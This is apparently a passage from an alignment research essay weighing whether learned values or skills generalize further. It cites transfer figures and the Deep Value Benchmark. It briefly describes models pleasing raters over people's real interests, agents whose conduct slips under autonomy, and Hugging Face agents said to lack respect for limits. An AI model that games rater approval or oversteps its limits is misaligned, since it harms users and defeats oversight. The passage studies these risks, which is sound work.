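Both sides expect capable models to answer moral questions well, and both can accept that traits spread from one subject to another. They make different predictions about how a model will behave when knowing human values isn't enough to ensure good conduct.

| Situation | If values carry over further | If skills carry over further |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained in conversation starts to work as an agent | Its conduct holds up at least as well as its skill | Its skill holds up, but its conduct often slips |
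| What raters approve of stops matching what is good for people | The model does what is good for people | The model does what raters approve of |
| Agents learn on their own for longer periods | Among competent runs, the share with bad conduct stays level or falls | That share rises |

The first row calls for a direct comparison of how much of each kind of training gain carries over to new situations. In the work at OpenAI, training raised the score on new conversations testing the same traits by 20.1 points and the average score on the 53 other tests by 9.1, so about 45% carried over. In the household experiment by Jiang and colleagues, about 37% of the gain from ordinary training on heating tasks carried over to the unpractised cooling tasks. These figures can't settle the comparison because they come from different models, scales and sizes of shift. A single experiment could measure both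 by training one model in conduct and skill on the same tasks, then testing both on the same unfamiliar tasks.

For the second row, researchers need situations that separate a deep value from a shallow preference that accompanied it. The *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) first shows a model choices in which a value and a shallow preference always favor the same option, then choices in which they conflict. Scores range from 0, if the model always follows the shallow preference, to 1, if it always follows the value.

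The two sides disagree most about the third row, and each can avoid being refuted there. Pessimists can say that a well-behaved system has not yet generalized far enough. Optimists can say that a badly behaved one never had the intended values, since their argument begins "if people can give an AI system preferences at all". For example, optimists could say that the agents at Hugging Face had never been given a robust respect for limits in training. To make the claim testable, optimists would have to say in advance which tests a model must pass to count as having the values, and then accept its behavior when left to work alone as evidence for or against the claim.
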